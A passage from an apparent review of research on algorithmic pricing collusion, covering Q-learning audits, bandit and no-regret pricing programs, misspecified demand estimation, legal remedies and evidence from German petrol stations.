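The main evidence that the programs punish price cuts is that the cuts lose money. If undercutting is unprofitable, the agents have a good reason not to cut prices, however irregular their tables look. The forced one-period cut lost money in 946 pairs (92 percent). On average, the agent gained 0.035 in the period of the cut and then lost 0.208 in discounted profit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso agree with the 2020 experiment on this point.

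They then calculated the most profitable plan available to each agent against its partner's frozen table, allowing any sequence of prices of any length. This plan raised discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already doing as well as possible, and only one pair consisted of two such agents.

Both findings can be true because they concern different departures. In the forced-cut test, the agent cuts its price once and then returns to its old policy, which usually means charging low prices along with its partner for a few periods. The best plan also changes what the agent does after the cut.

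Suppose that two agents each charge 1.78 and earn 0.323 per period. One cuts its price to 1.62 and earns 0.355, and its partner responds with 1.54 in the next period. The first agent's old policy would also choose a low price in that period, but suppose that it charges 1.85 instead, and that the partner's table happens to hold 1.93 for that unusual combination. If the partner then stays at 1.93 while the agent charges 1.66, the agent earns only 0.17 in the period when the partner charges 1.54, but 0.41 in every period after that. With a discount factor d of 0.95, the whole plan is worth nearly a quarter more than staying at 1.78.

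The table entries in this example are invented, but the best plans in the audit must often work similarly. If its partner stayed at 1.78 and never reacted, an agent could earn at most about 10 percent more than by matching that price. So when both agents charge 1.78, an agent can gain 17.5 percent only by leading its partner to even higher prices and undercutting it there.

The result seems to contradict the 2020 finding that agents lost only 0.2 percent of their profit through imperfect play. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read the earlier calculation as comparing each agent's price with the alternatives for one period, with the agent following its old policy afterwards. If they are right, 0.2 percent is not the full loss relative to the best possible plan. An agent that passed this one-period check in all 225 states could not do better with a plan of any length, but the 2020 agents almost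 never passed it in every state.

The amount of training also matters. Most pairs in the audit stopped training after two million periods, whether or not their policies had settled. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs under the 2020 experiment's stopping rule, the best plan gained 10.4 percent on average, and the forced cut still lost money in all five. Longer training seems to reduce the best plan's gain, although five pairs are too few to say by how much.

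Given these figures, the agents' collusion is partly genuine and partly spurious, in the terms Calvano and colleagues proposed. The expected response deters a simple price cut, which would explain why the agents' prices depend on d, but it does not deter a seller that plans several steps ahead.

### How fading exploration leaves the better plan untried

Early in training both agents set prices mostly at random, so each agent's estimates for unusual situations reflect a rival that doesn't respond to its prices. By the time the rival's policy has settled, the agents have almost stopped exploring, so they rarely return to those situations to correct their estimates.

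The little exploration that remains consists mostly of isolated choices, where an agent charges an unusual price for one period and then both agents follow their usual policies. Almost exactly the same thing happens in the forced-cut test, so the agents have had a fair chance to learn that such a cut is unprofitable. But the plan in the example needs three specific unusual prices in a row. An agent that explores in 2 percent of periods and picks among 15 prices will make that sequence of choices about once in 400 million periods.

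Early exploration may also explain why almost any disturbance makes prices fall. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that the best price against a rival choosing at random in the 2020 market is about 1.58. An agent that formed many of its entries against such a rival would tend to charge about that price whenever it left its usual path, whether the rival had just raised or cut its price.

As a further check, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso gave the agents more prices to choose from but no more training, so they explored each cell less. The collusion index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.24 with 100. They regard this as support for their account. But with 100 prices the table has a million cells, which leaves two periods of training per cell. An index of 0.24 corresponds to a price of about 1.58, which is the best price against a rival that prices at random. These agents had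 probably barely begun to respond to each other, so the result is weak evidence of what fully trained agents would do.

Small markets are a better comparison because agents there can try nearly everything. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) studied a simplified market with readable strategies and found that Q-learning agents learned to punish price cuts. The most successful agents used win-stay, lose-shift. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), a Q-learning agent in a small pricing game settled on a rule that punishes a cut for one period and then forgives it. Q-learning can therefore produce real punishment rules, but it is unclear whether it does so when the table is too large for the agents to explore properly.

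### New partners

A seller that had learned to punish price cuts could take that rule into another market. In the 2020 study, agents kept learning after they were given new partners, so they began to adapt at once. Turning learning off shows what the policies themselves contain.

In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) ran the test this way in a similar market with 20 prices. Their agents had reached average profit gains between 0.70 and 0.87 with their original partners. When the researchers paired agents from separate training runs, profits fell to about the competitive level and stayed there. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, which happens when a learning program fits the details of its training so closely that it fails elsewhere. Even two pairs that had settled on the same high price could respond to a price cut quite differently, so members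 of different pairs could not coordinate.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test in the original 15-price market with 2,000 random pairings, and the collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. It fell almost as far, to 0.138, when the new partners came from pairs that had charged the same price, so agreement on a price level was evidently not enough to sustain collusion with a new partner.

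But firms would probably not freeze their programs permanently. When Eschenbaum and colleagues let the rematched agents keep learning without exploration, the agents eventually returned to fairly high profits. In the 2020 experiment, this took tens of thousands of periods. If a period lasts five minutes, 30,000 periods take about three and a half months, which is a long but not absurd time to earn less than before. A change of partner therefore interrupts high prices but does not prevent them from returning.

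Firms could also design programs that work with more partners. Eschenbaum and colleagues let each agent see only its own last price and not its rival's. In some versions of the market, the agents then learned simpler policies that kept prices high even with a new partner. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, found that agents can learn reward-punishment schemes without observing the rival at all. In this mechanism, which he calls self-punishment, an agent that cuts its price then charges further low prices itself. An order to delete rivals' past prices from a program's inputs, one of the simpler remedies, might therefore leave prices high and make the coordination easier to transfer to new partners.

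### Time and a common design

Even if two agents learn to collude, their owners may gain almost nothing from it. den Boer and colleagues point out that with a discount factor d of 0.95, a firm's earnings after the first 165 periods make up less than 0.1 percent of its discounted profit. The agents need at least 400,000 periods to settle. During the first 165, they choose prices almost entirely at random, so any early profit depends on which prices the designer allowed.

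A firm that changes its prices every few minutes would use a value of d much closer to 1, which makes the distant future count for more. But in the two-price market, the share of pairs that learned a punishment strategy fell toward zero as d approached 1. A firm that trained its agent in a simulation first would face the rematching problem and would also have to know its customers' demand well enough to simulate it.

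The second part of the critique is about the choice of program. In the 2020 experiment, both sellers use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment. Den Boer and colleagues replaced one seller's program with Exp3, a standard learning method that picks prices at random but favours those that have earned more. With d at 0.9999, the switch raised that seller's discounted profit from 0.49 to 0.62, on a scale from 0 for competitive profit to 1 for monopoly profit. The profit of the seller that kept Q-learning fell to 0.26. A firm choosing its program independently would therefore have reason to switch, and to fear its rival switching.

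The version of *Artificial Collusion* that *Management Science* published in 2026 concludes that so much synchronisation "suggests the need for an explicit cartel agreement". The evidence supports a weaker conclusion. Klein obtained similar results with different learning rates, and the paper's 2022 version says the outcome should survive moderate differences in settings. Two firms might also use the same program because they bought the same popular product. Still, an investigator should try to explain a common design, since it does not follow from each firm's wish to earn more.

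All of these findings concern Q-learning, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* notes that there is no evidence that it is widespread in real pricing. The argument that prices must eventually repeat relies on a finite table and does not carry over to neural networks that choose from a continuous range of prices. According to *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Frick found that such programs can reach high prices after much shorter training than Q-learning needs, and other researchers have seen deep-learning agents lower their prices after a rival's cut. Most of the audit's tests would work on these agents too, but a forced price cut alone would leave the same doubt as before. In *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly*, Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria (2025) reviewed the research on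 both kinds of program and called the existence and identification of collusion "far from settled".

### What changes legally if the coordination belongs to the pair

The dispute matters more for proposals to change the law than for existing liability in the United States, where tacit collusion is lawful whether or not sellers punish price cuts. If a program contained a rule for punishing rivals, a legislature could prohibit that rule, and an expert could look for it in each firm's code. The audit suggests that there may be no such rule. One program's table would look like noise if examined alone, and it would produce nearly competitive prices when paired with a program it had not trained with. An investigator would therefore need both firms' programs, in the versions that ran together.

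The findings also weaken one of the plus factors, conduct against the firm's own interest. A learning agent may pass up a profitable plan because it never tried it. In that case, proof that undercutting would have been profitable shows a limit of the software, and plaintiffs would still need other evidence of an agreement.

What people do before and during training therefore matters more. If two firms arranged to train their programs against each other, or agreed on a common design so that the programs would coordinate, those dealings would be the agreement. Eschenbaum and colleagues recommend that policymakers focus on this kind of coordination. If the programs interacted only in the market, by adapting to posted prices, there may be no dealings between the firms to find, but customers would still pay the higher prices.

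A court or regulator could break up the pair without choosing a price itself, by ordering a firm to replace its program or retrain it separately. Prices would probably fall at first, but if both programs kept learning, the regulator might have to repeat the order or restrict how the programs learn.

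## Simpler programs that reach high prices without threats

The Q-learning agents in the 2020 experiment remember the last prices that both sellers charged, so they can punish a price cut. Many pricing programs are simpler. They record how much each of their own prices has earned, charge the one that looks best, and ignore what the rival charges. Such a program cannot threaten to punish a price cut, but two of them can still end up charging high prices. This usually happens because they misestimate what other prices would earn.

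### A market with two prices

Suppose two sellers each choose between a high price and a low price. If both charge the high price, each earns $8 a day, and if both charge the low price, each earns $5. If only one charges the low price, it earns $10 and its rival earns $2. A seller therefore earns more at the low price whatever its rival does, so competition should lead both to charge the low price.

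Each seller's program stores one profit estimate per price, starting at 6 for the high price and 7 for the low one. Every day it charges the price with the higher estimate, or the low price if the two are equal. It then moves the estimate for that price halfway toward the profit it earned. This is Q-learning with a single state, a learning rate of 0.5, no exploration and no weight on later profit. The table also shows a second version, in which each program revises both estimates every day.

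| Day | Revising only the price charged: both charge | Estimates afterwards (high, low) | Revising both prices: both charge | Estimates afterwards (high, low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | 6, 6 | low | 4, 6 |
| 2 | low | 6, 5.5 | low | 3, 5.5 |
| 3 | high | 7, 5.5 | low | 2.5, 5.25 |
| 4 | high | 7.5, 5.5 | low | 2.25, 5.125 |

In the first version, two days of earning $5 lower each program's estimate for the low price to 5.5. The high price now has the higher estimate, so both programs switch to it on the third day, earn $8 and stay there. A seller that went back to the low price alone would earn $10. But its program still estimates 5.5 for the low price, based on days when the rival charged it too, and never charges the low price again to correct that estimate.

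In the second version, each program also calculates what the price it did not charge would have earned against the rival's actual price. On the first day the high price would have earned $2, so its estimate falls from 6 to 4 and stays below the estimate for the low price. Starting both sellers at the high price would not help them either, because each program would calculate every day that the low price would have earned $10.

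### Why both estimates go wrong at once

The mistake in the first version depends on both programs changing their prices on the same day. If one had started with an estimate of 10 for the low price, it would still have been charging the low price when the other first tried the high one. The other would have earned $2 and gone back, and both sellers would have ended at the low price.

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, call this kind of link between independent programs spontaneous coupling. They studied Q-learning agents without memory in a game with the same structure as the example. Each of two players has $2 and can keep it or put it into a shared pool, which is multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2 and then split equally. A player always earns more by keeping the money, but both earn more if both contribute than if neither does. The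 agents learned to keep their money when the pool grew only a little, but contributed most of the time when it grew a lot.

These agents chose at random in 10 percent of periods, and their cooperation broke down and recovered in irregular cycles. While both contribute, an agent occasionally keeps its money by chance and does well, so its estimate of what keeping earns slowly rises. Eventually it keeps its money even when it isn't choosing at random. The other agent's contributions now earn little, and it soon stops contributing too. With both keeping their money, the estimate for keeping falls quickly. The estimate for contributing hardly changes, because neither agent contributes often, and it still reflects the time when both did. Both therefore go back to contributing.

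More exploration breaks the cycle, but if the pool grows by a factor of 1.8, the agents would have to choose at random in about two thirds of periods before they could no longer sustain mutual contribution. The proof assumes that both agents start with the same estimates, although simulations without that assumption gave similar averages.

Programs that learn slowly can also keep prices high after an accident that would end high prices between fast learners. Suppose the two sellers in the example have settled at the high price, with estimates of about 8 and 5.5, and seller A charges the low price once by accident. Seller B earns $2 that day, so its estimate for the high price drops to 5 and it switches to the low price. A's estimate for the low price has risen only to 7.75, so A returns to the high price, earns $2, and switches as well. Both then stay at the low price. If the programs moved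 their estimates only a tenth of the way each day, B's estimate would drop only to 7.4 and both would keep charging the high price.

Banchio and Mantegazza consider spontaneous coupling a form of collusion, because from the outside it looks like a cartel whose members cannot observe each other well and sometimes fall into price wars. It is spurious collusion under the definition that requires a reward-punishment scheme.

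### What a program can learn from

The two versions of the example correspond to asynchronous and synchronous updating in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023). An asynchronous program learns only from the price it charged, while a synchronous one also calculates what every other price would have earned that period.

They compared synchronous and asynchronous updating in a market where customers buy from the cheaper seller at any price up to 10 and each unit costs 2. The programs chose among 100 prices, had no memory and gave no weight to future profit. Their profit estimates all started above the highest possible profit, so the programs would try many prices before settling. With synchronous updating, all 100 runs reached a competitive price of 2.13 within about 105 periods. With asynchronous updating, the median final price was 8.34 and the lowest was 5.06.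 The asynchronous programs tend to settle when they happen to charge the same price and it earns more than their estimates for all the others, which is much easier at a high price.

More sellers made such accidents rarer. With three asynchronous sellers the median price fell to 2.84, and with ten almost every run was competitive. Random exploration had a smaller effect. The median final price was 4.15 even when the programs were still choosing at random about 40 percent of the time at the end of a 10,000-period training phase.

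Asker and colleagues got better results by giving the programs only the fact that customers buy no more when the price rises. After selling a certain amount at one price, a program could then infer that it would have sold no more at any higher price, and lower any estimates that were too high. Final prices were now between 2.03 and 3.84, although the programs still had no information about their rival's price.

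Asker and colleagues point out that a firm that invests in its pricing would probably use information of this kind. Even a shopkeeper who sees how much sells at one price can guess something about how much would sell at another. Asker and colleagues expect real programs to fall somewhere between the two extremes, so the median of 8.34 is better read as a warning about crude designs than as a forecast.

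When Asker and colleagues gave asynchronous programs a memory of past prices but still no weight on future profits, the median price was 8.75, close to the result without memory. With a discount factor of 0.95, it rose to the monopoly price of 10. Much of the increase above the competitive price in this market therefore did not need punishment. The memoryless agents in the 2020 experiment stayed close to the competitive price, probably because they tried each price far more often.

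Programs that update synchronously can still reach prices above the competitive level when they give weight to future profits. With memory and a discount factor of 0.95, they reached a median price of 6.25, while the highest competitive price was about 2.5. They could correctly calculate the immediate profit from a price cut, but not what would follow it, because they never tried one.

### Experiments that happen at the same time

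Random exploration has a useful side effect: two programs rarely try the same unusual price at once. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2020) studied a popular method that explores by formula instead. It belongs to a family called bandit algorithms, which choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. In every period, the program gives each price a score,

average profit so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of the period and n is how often the program has charged that price. It then charges the price with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for prices it has rarely tried, so it goes back to them now and then.

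In the two-price example, two such programs each try both prices once in the first two periods. Each records $8 for the high price and $5 for the low one if they try them in the same order, or $2 for the high price and $10 for the low one if they try them in opposite orders. Either way, their records are identical, and because the formula has no random element, they charge the same price in every later period. Whenever one tests the low price, the other does too, and each earns $5. Hansen and colleagues proved that in any market of this kind without random changes in demand, the share of periods at the low price shrinks toward zero.

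Random demand can make the two records differ. In one set of simulations, sellers chose among 91 prices, with a competitive price of 0.40 and a monopoly price of 0.80. The median price was 0.75 when demand was steady and 0.47 when it was very noisy. The two sellers' prices were within a cent of each other in 69 percent of the steady runs and 3 percent of the noisy ones. When the researchers replaced the formula with a program that picked a random price in 1 percent of periods, prices were close to competitive at every noise level. But *Naive Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) found that high prices can persist when the program uses randomness only to break ties.

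The same error can also be described as misjudging customers. In the earlier example with a competitive price of $4 and a monopoly price of $6, a seller charging p sells 12 − 2p + r units when its rival charges r. If the rival's price has always equalled its own, the seller's records show sales of 12 − p. Customers seem half as sensitive to price as they are, because every time the seller raised its price, the rival did too. The best price when demand is 12 − p is $6, so a seller that reads its own data accurately will choose the monopoly price.

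### Fitting a demand curve that leaves out the rival

In that account the sellers' prices move together because both use the same formula. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, proved that the correlation can also arise between sellers whose early prices are independent. They studied a rule they consider closer to common practice than Q-learning. A firm fits a straight line to its own past prices and sales, charges the price that would earn the most according to that line, adds the result to its records and repeats. The firm leaves rivals' prices out of the estimate, perhaps because it cannot see them or prefers a simpler model.

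Suppose the two sellers, whose competitive price is $4, begin by trying independent random prices averaging $3. Each correctly estimates that raising its price by a dollar loses it two sales. With the rival averaging $3, its demand looks like 15 − 2p, and the best price is $3.75. Both sellers therefore rise to $3.75 at about the same time. Each seller's sales fall from 9 to 8.25, a loss of only one sale per dollar, because the rival became more expensive too. With this new data, each seller lowers its estimate of how many sales it loses per dollar, so a further increase looks profitable. Both then raise their prices again, which lowers the estimates further.

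If the early random prices vary very little and the process runs long enough, the sellers in this example reach the monopoly price of $6. If they start at an average price between $4 and $6, they end up where they began. From $5, for example, both first lower their prices slightly, but this joint movement flattens the lines until $5 seems to them the best price.

Under the general theorem, prices end above the competitive level even if the firms' starting averages differ, as long as their early prices are similar enough and lie on the same side of that level. With two sellers, at least a quarter of all possible pairs of starting points meet these conditions. Baek and colleagues also simulated the rule with estimates from the Greater Boston rental market, where products and demand were more complicated, and prices again rose above the competitive level.

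The theorem assumes that random exploration stops after the initial phase. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) lets exploration continue. If sellers that ignore each other's prices keep experimenting at a steady rate, their estimates recover and prices become competitive. If they experiment less and less over time, prices can settle anywhere in a range. In simulations, identical sellers ended up near the competitive price in one run and near the collusive price in another.

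Wu and Zeevi also found that, in the market they studied, a seller earns more in the long run if its model includes rivals' prices. Each seller therefore has a reason to include them, even if, as Hansen and colleagues suggested, firms may jointly have an incentive to be "willfully misspecified", meaning that they knowingly use a model that leaves competitors out. Once one seller includes rivals' prices, prices become competitive. This is reassuring about firms that can observe their rivals cheaply and choose their software carefully, but a firm that keeps a simple model out of habit could still help to raise prices without meaning to.

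### Programs that minimise regret

Computer scientists have a standard that seems to rule out such mistakes. A program's regret is how much more profit it would have earned by charging the best single price throughout, given the prices its rival actually charged. A no-regret program's average regret per period shrinks toward zero, whatever the rival does. Two such programs could not stay at the high price in the two-price example. Each would earn $8 a day when the low price would have earned $10, so its regret would grow by $2 every day.

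The guarantee is weaker when prices vary. Imagine two sellers with no costs and one customer a day, who buys from the cheaper seller. Over eight days, both sellers charge $1 on four days, $2 on two days, $4 on one day and $8 on one day. They split the sales equally, so each earns $10. If one seller had instead kept a single price for all eight days, it would have won one sale at just below $8, two at just below $4, four at just below $2 or all eight at just below $1. Any of these prices would have earned it just under $8. So neither seller has any regret, although customers pay an average of $2.50 for something that costs nothing to make.

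Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, proved that the problem also exists under logit demand, the kind used in the 2020 experiment. If customers must buy something, some no-regret programs reach arbitrarily high prices against each other, even though the competitive price is finite. The no-regret standard therefore permits such prices, but in their simulations two common no-regret programs reached the competitive price.

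Swap regret, a stricter measure, is calculated separately for each price. On the day both sellers charged $8, a seller would have earned almost $8 instead of $4 by charging slightly less, so the schedule fails this test. Earlier researchers had proved that if both sellers in a two-seller market have vanishing swap regret, average prices become competitive. That made the measure attractive for audits of pricing software.

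However, the proof requires both sellers to pass. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies a market in which one seller installs a no-regret program and the other then chooses how to set its own prices. Prices can stay high even if the second seller never reacts to the first. Suppose customers will pay at most $1, production costs nothing, and the second seller draws a random price between $0 and $1 every day. If the first seller charges q, it makes the sale with probability 1 − q, so its program learns to charge $0.50 and earns an average of $0.25 a day. The second seller makes the sale whenever it draws a lower price, and earns an average of $0.125 a day. Customers therefore pay $0.375 on average, whereas competition would bring the price close to zero.

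Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that whenever the second seller does at least as well as it would by pricing at random, both sellers earn at least a fixed share of the monopoly revenue. The share in the proof is small, but their numerical results suggest that prices can reach about 74 percent of the monopoly level. If the first seller's program has no swap regret, the second seller can also use a fixed random pricing rule that leaves neither firm with a reason to change its program. High prices can then be stable without threats or a failure to optimise, which many economists had thought impossible.

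The second seller keeps its prices high because a lasting cut would teach the first program to charge less. This arguably deters price cuts as a threat would. But the first program lowers its price only when doing so is profitable, as any competitor would, and a law against retaliation could hardly prohibit that.

Nisan and Zerah found a broader class of programs that cannot sustain high prices with each other. They call a program domination-avoiding if it learns to stop charging a price that has nearly always earned less than one particular alternative would have. In the two-price example, the low price would have earned more than the high one every day, so such a program would give up the high price. With many prices, the programs drop the highest ones first. Once neither seller charges those, the next highest become worse than some lower price, so the programs drop them too, and the process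 repeats. Under logit demand, two such programs eventually charge close to the competitive price almost all the time.

The class includes programs with no swap regret and many common no-regret programs. One of these is Exp3, which den Boer and colleagues substituted for Q-learning. Exp3 learns only from the prices it charges, so a program that explores suitably can avoid stale estimates without seeing its rival's prices. Q-learning with memory falls outside the class because it can give up profit today to earn more later. Nisan and Zerah regard this as the main limit of their result, since any program that can plan ahead may fall outside it.

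### Telling the causes apart

Two sellers charging the same high price may be using programs that punish price cuts, misread their customers, or rely on old estimates. An investigator can distinguish these cases by forcing a price cut, but only after switching learning off. In the two-price example with learning on, A's single cut made B charge the low price the next day. That looks like retaliation, but B's program had no data on A's price and was responding only to the fall in its own profit. With learning off, B would have kept charging the high price.

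Each program's records can then help narrow down the cause. For a stale estimate, an investigator would check when the program last tried a lower price and what the rival was charging at the time. For a misread demand curve, the investigator could refit the curve with the rival's prices included and see whether customers are more sensitive to price than the program had estimated. Neither check would show that the firm intended the result, but if the firm had ignored an engineer's warning that the rival's prices were left out, that would be evidence of fault.

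The remedies for retaliation and for estimation errors conflict. An order to delete rivals' prices from a program's inputs is meant to stop retaliation. But it would also prevent synchronous updating, which needs those prices, and force the program to fit a demand curve without them. If the high prices were really caused by an estimation error, the order could raise them further. For such errors, a regulator would do better to require independent random experiments or more information about rivals, even though competition lawyers usually worry when competitors know more about each other's prices.

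## Petrol stations in Germany and other evidence from real markets

The programs described so far set prices in simulated markets, where researchers can read the code and calculate the competitive price. Real firms rarely disclose what pricing software they use. German petrol stations are easier to study than most businesses because their prices are public. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues used these prices to study what happened as pricing software spread through the country. They found that software raised a station's margin, the gap between its pump price before tax and the wholesale price, but only if the station had rivals nearby. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software.

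### Working out who had adopted

Germany began publishing station prices in 2013, partly because the authorities were worried about tacit collusion. Stations must report every price change within a minute, and apps show drivers the new prices. The same data let a pricing program detect a rival's price cut almost immediately.

A draft of the study (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) covers about 16,000 stations from 2016 to 2018, with an average margin of 8.3 cents a litre. The researchers treated each postcode as a separate market, which gave them 2,094 markets with one station and 1,307 with two. They had no data on sales or on which stations used pricing software.

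They therefore inferred adoption from changes in behaviour. For each station, they found the week when each of three measures changed most sharply: how often the station changed its price, how large those changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these sharp changes came within four weeks of each other. By this test, 3,323 stations adopted, more than half of them in the spring and summer of 2017. A trade magazine reported that such software had become available in Germany that summer.

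Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the study, summarised its final version in an article with the same title. That version dropped the size of price changes as a measure and added two others, a station's reactions to crude oil prices and to local weather. It classified about 20 percent of stations as adopters.

### Why the researchers looked at brands

A direct comparison of stations with and without the software showed almost no effect on margins. But stations choose whether to adopt, and the adopters were in denser areas with more competition. If stations tend to buy the software when they expect margins to fall, the comparison will hide any increase the software causes.

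The researchers needed a reason for adoption unrelated to a station's local conditions, so they used the share of the brand's other stations that had already adopted the software. Headquarters can train staff and subsidise equipment, so a station is more likely to adopt if its brand supports the software. In the 2021 draft, an increase of ten percentage points in the brand's share raised a station's own chance of adopting by about 6.5 percentage points. The researchers then used the brand's share as an instrument, meaning that they estimated how margins changed with only the brand-driven part of adoption.

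The brand instrument fails if headquarters changed something else at the same time. If a brand issued new pricing guidelines in 2017, for example, those guidelines could have caused both the breaks in behaviour and the higher margins. The researchers got similar results for individual stations when they used local broadband quality as the instrument. But their broadband data could not distinguish two stations in the same postcode, so the findings on two-station markets depend on the brand instrument.

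### How much margins rose

The table shows the estimates from the 2021 draft, with 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from its standard errors.

| Stations or markets | Change in average margin (cents per litre) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All adopting stations | +0.8 | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| Adopters with no rival in the postcode | +0.3 | −0.7 to 1.3 |
| Adopters with rivals in the postcode | +0.9 | 0.5 to 1.3 |
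| Two-station markets, one adopter | −0.8 | −2.4 to 0.8 |
| Two-station markets, two adopters | +3.2 | 0.8 to 5.6 |

According to Clark and Ershov, the final version of the German study found that adopting algorithmic pricing raised margins by about 15 percent overall, and by almost 40 percent in markets of two or three stations that all adopted. In markets with two adopters, the increase was 38 percent. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) quotes a figure of 28 percent for two-station markets, which appeared in an earlier draft of the study.

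If the software merely tracked costs or demand better, it should also help stations without rivals, so the researchers take the difference between stations with and without rivals as a sign that competition weakened. In the 2021 draft, the estimate for stations without rivals is too imprecise to rule out an equal increase. Clark and Ershov do report a much stronger effect on stations with rivals in the final version. The result for two adopters is also uncertain because it comes from only about 100 markets.

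The test for adoption surely misclassified some stations. More than 13,000 stations had a significant break in at least one measure, so many breaks must have had causes other than adoption. The test might also have counted a station as an adopter only because it was reacting to a rival that had adopted. That cannot have happened in every market, since in 390 of the two-station markets no more than one station ever counted as an adopter.

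Adopters that the test missed could have inflated the estimates, although they could not have created an effect where there was none. The researchers argue that missed adopters would make the effect look smaller, which is true of a direct comparison, but an estimate that uses an instrument can err in the other direction. Suppose support from headquarters leads 20 more stations in every hundred to adopt, and the average margin across the hundred rises by 0.2 cents. Each new adopter then gained 1 cent. If the test detects only ten of the 20, the calculation divides the whole increase among those ten and gives 2 cents each.

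### The year before margins rose

In two-station markets, margins were 0.6 cents higher in the first six months after both stations had adopted pricing programs and 1.2 cents higher in the next six. After a year they were 3.9 cents higher, and only this increase was statistically significant at the 95 percent level. Assad and colleagues take the delay as a sign that the programs were learning to collude. They note that profits in the 2020 simulation hardly changed for the first 500,000 periods, which they equate to at least a year. The comparison is loose, because 500,000 periods take about a year if each lasts one minute and nearly five years if each lasts five minutes.

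The researchers also point out that human cartels, including the vitamin cartels of the 1990s, have needed a long time to raise prices. So the delay does not show whether programs or people were learning. Managers could have noticed over a year that price cuts no longer won customers, and changed the software's settings. But one supplier said that 80 to 90 percent of station owners did not change the software's default operation.

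Assad and colleagues considered whether the programs might simply have failed to compete. If so, they argue, margins would have been high from the start and might then have fallen. But Baek and colleagues showed that one such failure can also produce a gradual rise, because sellers that leave their rival out of their demand estimates can raise prices step by step.

### Punishing a price cut or just matching it

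After both stations had adopted the pricing programs, each became 18 percentage points more likely to answer the other's price cut with its own within five minutes, but no more likely to respond to a price increase. Before adoption, the station that usually charged more had undercut the other on about 10 percent of days, and this practically stopped. Assad and colleagues conclude that the programs learned from each other that undercutting is unprofitable.

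Adopters were identified partly by how fast they responded, so the finding that they respond faster is partly circular. The difference between cuts and increases is more informative, but a fixed rule of matching every price cut would also produce it. In the example where the competitive price is $4 and the monopoly price is $6, a seller that cuts its price from $6 to $5 and is matched at once earns $35 a day instead of $36, so it has no reason to cut. In 2015 Shell promised its loyalty-card holders the lowest price among the ten nearest stations, and two studies found that average petrol prices quickly rose.

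Matching price cuts helps keep prices high, but it does not raise them. A seller that goes from $4 to $5 alone earns $30 instead of $32. But petrol prices often follow Edgeworth cycles like those in Klein's simulations, so they jump from time to time anyway. If matching discourages stations from undercutting each other between jumps, the average price rises even if no program has learned to lead price increases. Under this explanation, the software has to learn less than in the researchers' account, but the delay remains unexplained.

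Examining the code might settle the question, but the researchers do not know which programs the stations used. Harrington (2024) writes that software from a2i Systems, a Danish company, was widely adopted in Germany. The company told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active there, despite advertising to the contrary. In a published description of its method, a neural network predicts results from a station's own prices, rivals' prices, sales and traffic. The description does not mention exploration. In standard theory, programs that learn only from rivals' past behaviour and choose the best price for the present cannot reach a collusive equilibrium. The researchers acknowledge this but think that the software may also plan future prices.

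They also do not know whether neighbouring stations bought their pricing software from the same supplier. A supplier that received data from both stations could act as the hub of a conspiracy, whereas two unconnected programs could respond only to posted prices. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of petrol-pricing software, which would help distinguish these cases.

### Faster sellers and repricing cycles

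Pricing software can also raise prices without collusion if some sellers can change their prices faster than others. Brown and MacKay, in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, study how such software commits a firm to reacting to its competitors. Suppose in the $4 example one seller sets its price once a week, and the other's program always responds immediately with its most profitable price. For every dollar the slow seller adds, the fast one adds 25 cents. The slow seller therefore loses fewer customers by raising its price than it would if its rival's price stayed the same. Its most profitable price is about $4.29, and the fast seller then charges about $4.07. The slow seller earns $32.14 a day and the fast one $33.15, compared with $32 each at the competitive price of $4. Both prices are above the competitive level, but neither seller is threatening the other or passing up a more profitable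 price.

Assad and colleagues tested this explanation on German stations. When only one of two neighbours adopted, they found no significant change in the other's margin, so they concluded that the model did not apply there. The test may have missed a small effect. The average margin in the example rises by about 4 percent. In Germany, that would be less than half a cent a litre, which is within the confidence interval for markets with one adopter.

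On Amazon, sellers often use repricing tools whose rules they choose themselves. These tools, which the economist Leon Musolff studied in 2022, can also produce Edgeworth cycles. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes Musolff's findings as "consistent with tacit collusion". A repricing rule is much easier to interpret than a neural network, because a person chose it. If a seller wrote a rule to raise its price so that rivals would follow, the rule would be evidence of purpose, though it would not prove an agreement.

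Self-learning pricing tools are probably less common than simpler ones. Tobias Werner's *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* cites a survey in which the suppliers of 27 percent of third-party pricing tools for online sellers claimed to use self-learning algorithms, while 44 percent of suppliers relied on simpler methods such as fixed rules. Werner also mentions a pricing system at the Chinese retailer Alibaba that used a form of Q-learning.

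### How people price in the same market

People also collude tacitly, so a high price does not by itself show that software made a market less competitive. Werner compared people and Q-learning agents in the same simple market. In each round, 60 simulated customers bought from the cheapest seller at any price up to 4. Sellers had no costs and chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5. Werner took 1 as the competitive price, and the monopoly price was 4. People played three games of 25, 17 and 11 rounds, with new partners each time. Any programs they faced used fixed policies and did not learn during play.

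| Sellers | Average price |
|---|---|
| Two people | 2.48 |
| One person and one program | 2.61 |
| Two programs | 3.97 |
| Three people | 1.86 |
| Two people and one program | 1.32 |
| One person and two programs | 2.48 |
| Three programs | 2.26 |

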